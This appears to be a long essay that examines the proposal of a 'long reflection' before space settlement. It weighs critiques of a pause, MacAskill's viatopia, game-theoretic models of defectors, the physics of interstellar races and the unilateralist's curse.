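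Schwitzgebel softened his position in the comments under *Against Longtermism* after a reader argued that even a 1 per cent chance of permanently low risk would dominate the calculation, because the future would then be so large. He allowed that 1 per cent might be reasonable, and that his argument about rising risk might not be enough on its own. A 1 per cent chance is enough to justify working towards security, but it gives little reason to expect a pause to last.

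The route to security he found most plausible was for humanity to spread so far among the stars that no single disaster could reach everyone. Schwitzgebel notes that Ord thinks settling the solar system or a few nearby stars would not separate the risks enough, so humanity would have to spread very widely. If that is the only way to become secure, people cannot put security first and postpone settlement until they have finished reflecting.

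## The case for reflecting without a pause

Some critics reject the pause altogether and want people to keep thinking about what is valuable while the economy grows and humanity spreads into space. One, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause would make people worse at moral thinking. If he is right, a pause could end in a bad choice even if it survived defectors.

The critic is responding to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and he admits to reading it harshly. He isn't sure MacAskill would forbid economic growth during the reflection, but he attacks a version of the proposal that does, because he thinks future generations might adopt it if nobody objected. He allows that a better version might escape his criticism. The passages he quotes are milder than his reading. MacAskill writes that faster growth or higher fertility doesn't show a society to be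 morally better, which doesn't imply that either should be forbidden. MacAskill does say that many centuries of reflection would be worth having before anyone settles other stars. The critic therefore has to show that a ban on settlement would do the damage he describes, or that people would turn it into a broader ban.

### Thinking without competition

The critic argues that the pressure to survive and compete has kept human thinking tied to reality. A tribe whose beliefs drifted too far from the facts would stop catching game. Later, groups that misunderstood the world lost wars, and firms that misjudge their customers still fail. He expects a society without such pressures to lose touch with reality, and mentions Tokugawa Japan, which shut out the world and, as far as he knows, made no great advance.

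One objection is that people learn what works from hunting and trade, which may have little to do with what is right. The critic answers that some moral questions may depend on facts. The value of autonomy, for example, depends partly on what happens when people are free to choose. He puts more weight on the habits that practical work trains, such as following a chain of reasoning and staying open to new arguments. Engineers need not do philosophy themselves, he argues, because their work raises the status of careful thought throughout society.

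Those habits are useful, but competition selects for whatever wins. Slave-owning societies competed successfully for thousands of years. A civilisation could excel at war, trade and engineering and still defend slavery, as Aristotle did. A selective pause would also leave nearly all practical work in place. Engineering has not suffered from our current inability to settle other stars.

Two commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* make a related point that is harder to dismiss. One argues that people have moral experience only of situations they have lived in, so their judgments about very different ones are like a trend line extended far beyond the data. The commenter imagines a pupil who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and finds in her first month on the job that she hates it. A civilisation might likewise debate life among the stars for ten thousand years and learn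 less than it would from one settlement. The commenter suggests that people may need to take small steps, see what happens and deliberate again. The other commenter compares pausing AI now to learning how to build a skyscraper by building a treehouse.

This is good advice for steps that people can take gradually and reverse. A settlement on Mars could teach its founders a great deal and could close if it went badly. But the first commenter's next example is a civilisation that converts the whole universe, including its own members, into matter that feels only happiness. Unlike the doctor, who can change careers, that civilisation would have nobody left to notice the mistake.

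### Catchy ideas and moral propaganda

The critic borrows Richard Dawkins's comparison of ideas to genes. Ideas pass from person to person, change on the way, and compete for believers. An idea can spread by helping its believers survive and have children, but the critic thinks this advantage would shrink with little war, limits on population and no new territory. People would still adopt some ideas for good reasons. They would adopt others because those ideas were fun to believe, made them look good, helped them claim resources as a group, or shamed anyone who disagreed. He fears that these would outcompete the ideas people had good reasons to adopt.

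His evidence is that, in his view, ideologies with little regard for truth have taken hold more firmly in universities than in firms. An employer who hires for opinions instead of ability loses money, while academics face almost no penalty for bias against a colleague. This is one person's impression, and firms can also make money by selling comforting falsehoods. Universities have produced a great deal of reliable science with little help from markets, because experiments and proofs expose mistakes. Moral philosophy has no check as good as these, which is a serious problem for any reflection, but the problem already exists today.

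The only safeguard in MacAskill's book is to discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in power. The critic replies that outright lies do less harm in universities than subtler faults, such as rerunning an analysis until it gives the expected answer, or avoiding research that might bring disapproval. He is right that a world devoted to moral inquiry would need a higher standard than not lying, but it is much less clear who could enforce one.

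Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar worry with MacAskill on the Dwarkesh Podcast. MacAskill thinks that if history were rerun, people would probably end up with worse moral views than today's, since they might never abolish slavery or establish democracy. Patel asked whether that makes a long reflection dangerous. If moral change is a random walk and people have been lucky so far, another thousand years of it might take them back towards the average. MacAskill answered that moral progress is not generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. That is probably true, but the critic is asking which of those forces would be strongest during a pause.

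The critic next argues that while an economy grows, most people can become better off without taking anything from others. When growth stops, one person's gain has to be another's loss, and people put less effort into producing things and more into politics. Because moral arguments help people win such contests, he expects a great deal of propaganda from people who have decided in advance that they deserve a larger share.

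This seems plausible for a broad pause. For a selective pause, much depends on its length. The sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Suppose people already used all the sunlight that falls on Earth, far more than they use today, and increased their use by 2 per cent a year. They would need the sun's entire output after about 1,100 years. A ban on leaving the solar system therefore need not limit growth during a reflection of a few centuries, but growth of this kind would end early in a 10,000-year reflection.

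Lifting the ban would hardly help. The Milky Way has some 100 billion stars, and even if each were as bright as the sun, using all of them would let energy use grow at 2 per cent a year for only about 1,300 more years. Light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could reach most of the stars in time. Growth in energy use has to slow with or without a pause, though people might keep getting richer by using energy better. Growth also would not ease the contest for status that Dai describes, because it cannot give everyone a higher rank.

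A commenter on the critic's essay adds that comfort might affect people's values in another way. Many dedicated altruists are driven to altruism by something like desperation about the state of the world. In a long reflection, people would already have dealt with the worst problems or put them on hold, so fewer might form their values around an urgent cause. The commenter doesn't call this good or bad, but it means the setting would influence the conclusions people reach.

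### Migration as a test of societies

MacAskill's book suggests migration as a partial substitute for harsher kinds of competition. If people leave one society for another, that is at least some evidence that the second is better for them. The critic accepts that moving is a more credible signal than talk, and that people's ability to flee has often restrained their rulers.

He objects that a society can be pleasant because others bear the burden of sustaining it. In one example, people in one country have many children, while people in a slightly happier country have none, and migrants keep moving from the first to the second. The childless country ranks higher by migration, although it would die out without the other. The count therefore needs correcting, but it may still be useful. Its worse defect as a moral test is that it records only what is good for people who can move. A country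 with cruel farms might attract as many migrants as one without them, and the interests of animals and future generations would not affect the result.

The critic's other objection is that the reflection might stop migration altogether. MacAskill wanted to prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, and suggested that this could require limits on a country's population, much as antitrust law restrains companies. The critic thinks the United States and its allies might already be that strong, in which case they would have to close their borders at once. If people elsewhere saw a country approaching its limit, they might all rush to get in first. And if births pushed a country over the limit, he sees no obvious way to enforce it without atrocities.

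A strict limit would ruin the test, but MacAskill raised it only as a possibility, and nuclear-armed rivals make the example of conquest doubtful. The critic himself points to a milder rule in antitrust law, which lets a company become a monopoly by being better than its competitors and forbids only unfair methods. A similar rule for countries would allow growth through immigration but not through conquest or slavery.

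He concludes that reflection should run alongside economic growth and the settlement of other galaxies. If moral progress turned out to be impossible, he would prefer that humanity at least make material progress. His argument gives good reasons to keep growth, rivalry and free movement during a reflection, and so to prefer a selective pause to a broad one. It gives much weaker reasons to settle the galaxy early.

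### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines a viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A society can aim for a viatopia without knowing what its final destination should be, just as people lost in the wilderness can see the sense in climbing to higher ground before they know where to go.

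He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found such ideals appalling. "Protopians" (the futurist Kevin Kelly's term) solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees much to like in this, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some way to rank them. They might have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

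*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026), a copy of the essay with fuller notes, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If the only alternative to such an outcome were an empty future worth nothing, a viatopia would need at least a 50 per cent chance of reaching it. If the alternative were as bad as the best outcome is good, it would need a 75 per cent chance.

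This definition does not require a pause, so a growing society could meet it. A long reflection might not. Suppose, for example, that a completed pause always led to the best outcome and a failed one was worth nothing. A 10,000-year pause would then qualify only if each of its 500 generations had less than about a one in 720 chance of breaking it.

MacAskill gives a provisional list of what such a society might need. Some items, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk, would help people whatever future they wanted. Others would help them choose well. A wide variety of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win out over time. The arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Because the list includes wealth and scientific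 knowledge, the stagnation argument has little force against viatopia. But requiring stability raises again the question of who would stop people from overturning the arrangements.

One possible model is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on others. MacAskill's version relies on free choice to let the best societies prevail, so it has the same problems as using migration to judge societies.

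In comments on the essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's comparison with a teenager, who can benefit from an education before choosing a career, answers this fairly well for wealth and safety, but less convincingly for the requirement that better arguments should win. Dai, another commenter, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority lack the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He thinks a solution may require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is so convincing everyone accepts it. A long reflection would face the same problem, though it would allow more time to solve it.

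Mathers also noticed that the essay did not discuss concentrated power. MacAskill discussed it a month later with Wiblin (2026) in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. He wants power widely distributed because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and would be less likely to improve them with no one to answer to. He compared viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which he said set up a process that left room for experiment instead of fixing a particular outcome.

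Another commenter proposed leaving most of this to markets, with taxes on harmful side effects and rules against monopoly. Ord replied that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world with one very rich person and eight billion miserable ones could meet that condition. The commenter agreed that this approach would also require substantial redistribution, so growth without a pause would still need political decisions about who gets what.

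### Before or after superintelligence

Dai regards viatopia as a close relative of the long reflection, but says MacAskill explicitly framed it as coming after superintelligence. Dai and Ord both place the long reflection before superintelligence. MacAskill's essay supports Dai's reading, since he begins by asking what should follow if the companies now racing to build superintelligence succeed. But a society that had decided not to build superintelligence could also satisfy his formal definition of viatopia.

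The order affects how long people would need to reflect. MacAskill suggests that superintelligence could do so much thinking that reflection might take little calendar time, which would give defectors less time to act. But people would first have to build superintelligence, one of the steps Ord most wants to delay. Tristan Katz, commenting on the essay, thought that anyone who describes a good future with superintelligence should also say that the best course is to delay it until it is safe.

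*The most important thing we'll ever do* falls between these positions. It argues for a long period of deliberation before anyone takes over space, because whoever gets there first will probably make very serious moral mistakes. Superintelligent AI philosophers would do much of the thinking, so the proposal would pause space settlement but not AI.

### Keeping options open piece by piece

MacAskill suggests more limited measures in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), but warns that nobody has examined them in depth and that some may be harmful. Several would delay particular uses of space while the rest of the economy carried on. Governments could ban claims to certain kinds or quantities of resources, or require international approval for them. A new space law could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow it only for verified scientific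 purposes.

He thinks an advocate could get such a clause adopted without much resistance. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* similarly suggests that agreement may be easiest on non-urgent matters, such as settlement beyond the solar system, although powerful actors lead the negotiations. But governments may agree so readily only because they don't expect the clause to bind them, and it wouldn't really be tested until someone was ready to launch.

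Other restrictions would take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. This avoids restraining an industry that is still small, but it may leave little time to act. MacAskill considers an economy that doubles every six months. At that rate, a space economy would grow from 1 per cent of the size of Earth's present economy to its full size in a little over three years.

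He also recommends time limits on new laws and institutions, which could expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renewed them. If AI systems were doing most of the thinking, the limit could instead depend on how much computation had taken place. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill says that starting with interim agreements helped to bring in countries other than the United States.

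If a company's claim to mine an asteroid expires after 20 years, later generations can decide again who may use it, but if a ban on interstellar travel expires, anyone may leave. Requiring the ban to be renewed every 20 years would make a permanent pause less likely, but over 10,000 years it would give people 500 occasions to end the ban too early.

The more important of these measures are small selective pauses, so they can fail in the same way as a larger pause. MacAskill himself thinks the world probably won't choose to delay acquiring space resources on a large scale. He considers it reasonably likely that whichever country or company seizes them first will keep them indefinitely.

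### What would have to be true

Reflecting without a pause works only if people can recognise a mistaken step before it irreversibly closes off other options. Economic growth and most new technologies often allow this, but space settlement may not. MacAskill expects that people may realise widespread settlement is coming only a few years before it happens. If a moral question would take unaided humans 300 years to answer, AI would have to speed up the work a hundredfold for them to answer it in three.

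An early lead could also decide who gets to take the later steps. In an episode listed in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying, the company could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. Rivals might fight back with jamming, hacking or strikes on launch sites. If they failed, later reflection in their countries might have little influence on what happens in space.

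Even a plan designed to allow settlement may need a delay. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every ship leaving the solar system carry an AI system to enforce a few universal rules, while the settlers otherwise govern themselves. The plan might delay the first ships until people had reflected enough to choose the rules, and perhaps until technology was nearly mature. Its proponents concede that adopting the rules would itself be a lock-in event.

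## When breaking the pause pays

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that a long reflection would collapse once people understood their own incentives. He imagines people who believe that being the first to explore the galaxy is worth more than the safety gained by waiting. For them, breaking the pause is selfishly rational, and if everybody knows this, everybody expects someone to break it. As this seems more likely, people expect to gain less by waiting and are more tempted to go first. Stocker concludes that everybody would know the pause had no chance of being completed. Hanson cites the essay approvingly in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*.

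The feedback Stocker describes is real, but it doesn't always drive cooperation to zero. Bank runs work in much the same way. Depositors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first, yet most banks survive most rumours, because a depositor who expects others to leave their money in does better by doing the same.

### A model of the decision

A small model helps to separate the two cases. It is invented for illustration and does not come from Stocker or his critics.

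An actor who could take the forbidden step has to choose between going and holding back. If it goes, there is a chance *d* that others stop it and impose a penalty *L*. Otherwise it receives *G*, the gain from going first. If it holds back, it believes there is a chance *p* that everyone else will hold back too, and it then receives *C*, the value to it of a completed pause. Otherwise somebody beats it to the prize, and it receives only *B*. Breaking the pause pays if

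(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* > *pC* + (1 − *p*)*B*.

Let *C* be 100, *B* be 10 and *L* be zero. If the gain from going first is 80 and nobody can stop the actor, it does better by breaking the pause only if it thinks there is less than a 78 per cent chance that everyone else will wait. If others have an even chance of stopping the actor, that threshold falls to 33 per cent. If the gain is 120 and nobody can stop the actor, it should break the pause even when it is sure that everyone else will wait.

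The table gives the confidence in others that an actor needs before holding back makes sense.

| Gain from going first | Others cannot stop it | 25% chance of stopping it | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 78% | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 120 | Breaking always pays | 89% | 56% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Breaking always pays | Breaking always pays | Breaking always pays | Breaking always pays |

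With a gain of 80, the actor prefers a completed pause to going first, and would break the pause only if it doubted the others would keep it. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two self-sustaining outcomes. Either everyone keeps the pause because they expect the others to, or everyone rushes because they expect a rush. Stocker's feedback takes over only when confidence falls below the threshold.

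Without that condition, his conclusion follows only if going first is better than even a completed pause, after allowing for the chance of failure. The actors may then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking the pause whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone waited. A fairly small chance of failure can turn this back into an assurance game. If the gain from going first is 120, a one-in-six chance is enough, but if it is 1,000, the chance must be nine in ten.

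Stocker's argument regains much of its strength when there are many actors, because only one of them has to be strongly tempted. Suppose 20 actors could launch, nobody can stop a launch, and 19 of the actors have a gain of 80. If those 19 know that the twentieth has a gain of 120, they expect it to launch, so each has a reason to launch before it does.

Suspicion alone might be enough to end the pause. If each actor thinks that each of the other 19 has a 1 per cent chance of secretly being so strongly tempted, it will put the chance that they all keep to the pause at 83 per cent, and the pause can survive. If it thinks the chance is 2 per cent, that figure drops to 68 per cent and the pause collapses. Governments are unlikely to be able to judge one another's intentions that precisely.

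In the model, people also make the choice only once. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill considers an agreement between the United States and China to slow down AI. Either country might cheat in the hope of overtaking its rival before the rival noticed. But he expects spying to make cheating hard to hide, so the two countries would face the same choice repeatedly, and cooperation is much easier when each side can respond to the other's last move.

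This applies better to preparing for space settlement than to departing. Countries could limit how many launchers or power stations they built each year, check whether their rivals did the same, and respond if they didn't. Once a rival's fleet has left, they may have no later chance to respond.

### How long people have to hold

The longer a pause has to last, the less confident an actor should be that the others will keep to it. If the risk that somebody breaks the pause is 0.1 per cent a year, the pause has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000, and about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the risk has to be about 0.007 per cent a year, or one in 14,000.

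In the model, an actor with a gain of 80, whom nobody can stop, needs to be at least 78 per cent confident that the others will keep the pause. Over 10,000 years, that means a yearly risk of defection of no more than about one in 40,000. If the actor gave the pause only an even chance of lasting, it would do better to break it at once. A longer pause therefore gives defectors more time and gives everyone less reason to trust the arrangement from the start. An actor that could count on early warning of a rival's launch would have less to worry about, because it could wait and launch later if it had to.

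These figures assume that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. The true odds could be much better. Suppose nobody knows how good people are at keeping such a pause, and the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2 per cent or practically zero. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the pause now has about a 50 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, because in half of the cases it almost never breaks. Surviving the first few centuries would also be good evidence that the risk was low. And people might come to treat the forbidden step as unthinkable, although that could also make the pause permanent.

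The odds could also be much worse. At a constant risk of 0.001 per cent a year, a pause has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the risk starts there but doubles every century, perhaps because launches become cheaper and more groups can afford one, the pause has an even chance of breaking within about 940 years. Events in one year may also change the risk in later years. A false alarm could lower everyone's confidence at once and start the rush that people feared, while a failed attempt might raise confidence by showing that defectors get caught.

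### The prize in space

Whoever breaks a pause on space settlement may gain enormously. To sharpen the puzzle of why we see no aliens, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out in *Eternity in six hours* how a civilisation could send machines to every galaxy it could reach. They assumed only technology that seemed compatible with known physics and that humans might plausibly develop.

Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet and build more solar collectors, which orbit the sun and power more mining. If it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors, the machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and remove most of it in the last four. The collectors then power launchers that fire self-copying machines at other galaxies. Each machine carries a rocket to slow down, lands on an asteroid or planet,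 and builds whatever the next stage requires.

The table gives the results for three kinds of rocket. The launch times are for the case where the collectors' entire output goes to the launchers.

| Rocket used for braking | Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30-gram machines | Launch time with 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
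| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

The short times depend on the weight of the machine. Nobody knows how to make a 30-gram machine that can turn an asteroid into a factory. Armstrong and Sandberg support the estimate by pointing out that an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak, which makes more acorns. For the heavier machine, they used a much more conservative design from 1980.

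They also name dust between the galaxies as one of the weakest parts of the plan, because a collision at these speeds could destroy a probe. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they allow 40 probes per galaxy so that one should get through. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. By their formula, ten times as much dangerous dust would require hundreds of trillions of probes for each of the farthest galaxies, and they accept that travel beyond our small group of galaxies would then become problematic.

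A defector could target a single galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that launching two fission probes towards one would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in three years. That is far too much for a private group today, but trivial for a civilisation with even a small part of the solar collectors. As the total energy supply grows, they expect groups that strongly want to settle space to come closer to being able to do it alone. They mention space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and utilitarians who want to spread value as widely as possible.

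How much a defector gains also depends on what it wants. Suppose that 20 blocs would divide the 4.1 billion galaxies equally after a completed pause, giving each about 200 million. For people who want comfort, safety or a long life, the remaining 3.9 billion would add almost nothing. MacAskill similarly argues that a guaranteed 80 per cent of the vast wealth superintelligence might create is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. But some actors may value every extra galaxy as much as the last. For them, taking everything is worth 20 times as much as an equal share, and they would hold back only if others had at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping them. People who mainly want to outrank everyone else would not be satisfied with an equal share either.

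Distance weakens the selfish motive further. Even at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a probe would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Selfish people with ordinary lifespans would die long before it arrived, and also before a 10,000-year pause ended, so they have little personal stake in either. They would probably find asteroids more tempting than galaxies.

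Very long lives would increase what each person could gain from breaking the pause, as well as from completing it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects people with indefinite lifespans to have a stronger incentive to keep power, since they could enjoy it for longer. They would have a stronger incentive to seize a galaxy for the same reason. Stocker suggested, however, that longer lives might help people sustain the wait.

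### Whether a later ship could catch up

Going first is worth most if nobody who leaves later can overtake. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, found that later ships are unable to overtake only under certain conditions. If the first ship travels a distance *D* at speed *v*₁, a second ship with a faster speed *v*₂ arrives before it if it leaves less than *D*/*v*₁ − *D*/*v*₂ later. Over a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the speed by even about a billionth of the speed of light.

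The next table applies this rule to a defector travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light and a pursuer at 99 per cent. The calculation leaves out the expansion of the universe.

| Distance to the destination | Head start that the pursuer could make up |
|---|---|
| 10 light years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000 light years | 240 years |
| 50,000 light years, about half the width of the Milky Way | 12,000 years |
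| 1 billion light years | 240 million years |

Suppose a defector left in the slower kind of ship at the start of a 10,000-year pause, and everyone else finished reflecting before leaving in the faster kind. The defector would be the first to reach the stars within about 40,000 light years, which include a large part of the Milky Way, but the others would reach almost every other galaxy first. Because the universe is expanding, more than four-fifths of the galaxies that the faster ships could reach would also be too far away for a single journey at the slower speed.

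However, a defector would probably use the 10,000 years to prepare. It could settle nearby stars, use their energy to build faster ships, and send those to the distant galaxies. Sandberg gives an example in which one group puts 80 per cent of a solar system's resources into a journey of 200 light years and arrives after 240 years. Another group has slower ships that would take 361 years, but it can arrive in 214 by gathering resources from nearby stars first. It arrives first only if it spends between seven and 40 years gathering them.

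A head start can also become permanent. Dust, radiation and the need to brake all limit how fast a probe can usefully travel, so if a defector's probes are already close to that limit, later ones can't be much faster. And the defector may settle galaxies that recede out of reach before anyone else sets out. The claim that latecomers can't catch up is therefore most convincing when the defector has almost the best technology anyone will ever have. People who keep the pause might still have time to respond to a defector with poor technology, although responding would end the pause.

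Sandberg's analysis suggests that if two groups with mature technology race openly from the same place, the one with more resources can send faster probes to every target and win everything. The weaker group's best hope is to leave early and in secret, so it might be the most tempted to break a pause. A declining power, or a small group that expects the final settlement to ignore it, might therefore be a greater danger to the pause than the strongest country in the world.

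Even keen settlers may also have reason to wait for a while. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a long competition in which the fastest settlers come to dominate the frontier. In two versions of the model, settlers do best by staying at home until their economy's growth slows, because a larger economy can send out more ships. At 2 per cent a year, growth could continue within the solar system for more than a thousand years, but if energy use doubled every six months, it would rise from today's level to the sun's whole output in about 22 years. Hanson assumed that all settlers had the same preferences and technology, so his result gives little reason to expect a weak group to wait if it might never get another chance.

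### Whether the first claims would last

Reaching a star first is worth much less if somebody can take it away later. Hanson assumes that nobody could enforce property rights over unclaimed stars against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the first to arrive gets the star. MacAskill thinks space might be defence-dominant, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to take. If so, whoever claimed a star system could hold it indefinitely, and the first division of the stars would shape every later one.

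Defence has had the advantage before, for example when castles or trenches protected armies, but attackers eventually overcame it. MacAskill accepts this but argues that a civilisation may eventually discover every possible technology, and that if defence still has the advantage at that point, no new weapon will end it.

Sandberg offers one reason why defence might win. A civilisation that can turn matter into energy can threaten to burn up its own resources if anyone invades. The invader would then have used up a great deal of its own resources for nothing. As he notes, this deters only invaders who want the resources. It would not deter people who wanted to end a cruel civilisation, since they might be glad to see its resources destroyed. The threat also doesn't make a star system harder to wreck. A five-kilogram probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as a bomb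 of about 650 megatons, so distant enemies could do terrible damage without taking anything.

Other writers disagree about how peaceful a settled galaxy would be. In an essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Torres uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading through space might make humanity's annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this argument "largely flawed and unpersuasive". If Torres is right, the first settlers may not keep what they take, which makes going first less worthwhile than it looks. But fear of future wars could also persuade people to leave early and go as far away as possible.

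Defence-dominance would help a defector, but it would also protect each group's share from the others if people completed the pause and divided the stars by agreement. It makes the first division very hard to undo, whether or not that division is fair.

MacAskill mentions auctions and formal systems of allocation as alternatives to "finders keepers", though auctions would favour whoever was richest at the time. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that life on the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. If they allow an open race, competition will favour those who grab the most. If a pause produced an enforceable rule for dividing resources before anyone could leave, it would have reduced the prize for defecting, even if the pause broke soon afterwards.

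### Selfish and frightened defectors

Selfish defectors want territory, power or freedom for themselves. The model fits them best, and they should respond most to penalties and a good chance of being stopped. But Armstrong and Sandberg expect some criminals and oppressed groups to leave just to escape. These people might need only a few probes, and if they left fast enough in an unknown direction, pursuers might never catch them. Offering them a share of the future would not help much if they didn't trust whoever made the offer.

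Frightened defectors would prefer a completed pause but don't expect to get one. Armstrong and Sandberg describe alien civilisations in this position. Each would be happy to leave the universe empty, but worries that another will take the galaxies and use them as a base for something terrible. Each also knows that the others have the same worry, so taking everything first looks safest. The same reasoning could apply to countries on Earth.

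Even the people protecting the pause could have a reason to break it. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the surest way to stop others from escaping is to get everywhere first, with "police probes" that prevent unauthorised changes. The probes might leave the galaxies otherwise untouched, but whoever controlled them would have taken the largest step the pause was supposed to prevent.

Fear of a rival can change the mind of someone who sincerely wants to hold back. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an enormously powerful explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project, according to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).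 He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. Stocker also uses the Allied bomb to explain why breaking a long reflection might seem rational, but Rotblat's decision depended heavily on a mistaken belief about a rival.

That makes frightened defectors easier to influence than selfish ones. Reliable information about what rivals are doing could reassure the frightened ones, as could a guarantee that they would still receive something if another group broke the pause. In the model, an actor with a gain of 80 needs to be 78 per cent confident in the others if being beaten is worth 10, but only 60 per cent confident if it is worth 50. If being beaten were worth 80, that actor would have no reason to go first. But the guarantee would have to bind whoever had just broken the pause.

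### Defectors who mean well

A defector might believe that waiting is wrong and that breaking the pause would be best for everyone. Reassurance that others will hold back won't deter such a defector, because it only convinces them that nobody else will act. Penalties may not help much either, because some people will accept punishment for what they think is a great good.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use what they call the unilateralist's curse to explain why defectors are a problem even when nobody is selfish. Suppose that several actors can each take some step alone, and each estimates its value for the common good with some random error. If the step is actually harmful, most actors may see this, but a single actor who overestimates its value by enough will go ahead. The decision therefore depends on the most optimistic actor instead of the average one.

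In their model, *V* is the true value of the step and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. With *N* actors, the chance that at least one wrongly takes a harmful step is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the step is good. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with 20.

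A long pause makes this worse because new people keep making the judgment. Suppose breaking the pause is a much more obvious mistake, with a true value of −3. The chance that at least one of 20 actors goes ahead is under 3 per cent. But if 20 new actors judge independently in each of 500 generations, someone is almost certain to break the pause. Real judgments would not be independent, because people share evidence and learn from their predecessors, and this would lower the risk. But people can also share errors, so a whole generation might become too optimistic at once.

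The curse works in reverse when everyone has to agree before something can happen. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything weeps for him, and he has to stay because one giantess refuses. Somebody will probably end a pause too early if any actor can break it, and somebody may keep it going too long if any actor can veto its end. A long reflection could face both problems, since its rules may require broad agreement to finish while its technology lets one group leave.

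One proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", which asks people to become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to share information and reasons, which a long reflection would give people plenty of time to do. People can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on their own. Before acting, they should suppose that everyone else has considered the step and decided against it, then ask whether it still seems good. In one version of the model, with values and errors both measured in standard deviations, each of two actors should go ahead only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

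Potential defectors in a long reflection would have especially clear evidence that they were outliers, because they could see that everyone else with a suitable ship had stayed at home. But the case for the reflection begins with societies whose confident majorities were wrong about slavery. A reformer in one of those societies would have been right to give the majority's opinion little weight, and a defector could claim to be in the same position. The best reply is that opponents of slavery, unlike a defector, could argue for their view and act on it without making a choice for everyone who would ever live. The principle need only forbid launching, which leaves people free to keep their views and argue for them.

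In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often contain the problem. Many cities could probably afford to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. International negotiations, which exist for other reasons, also lead people to share what they know. Society sometimes benefits from overconfidence, as when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless.

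He thinks the curse is most serious for new technologies, in poorly regulated areas, and where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster. Early starships would meet at least two of these conditions. A well-enforced pause would regulate them, but Armstrong's point about institutions can't reassure anyone who doubts that people could enforce such a pause.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a broader objection. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle. People who acted without permission have often done good, and a rule against it might have prevented more good than harm. This is a strong reason not to apply the principle to ordinary life, and another reason to prefer a selective pause to a broad one.

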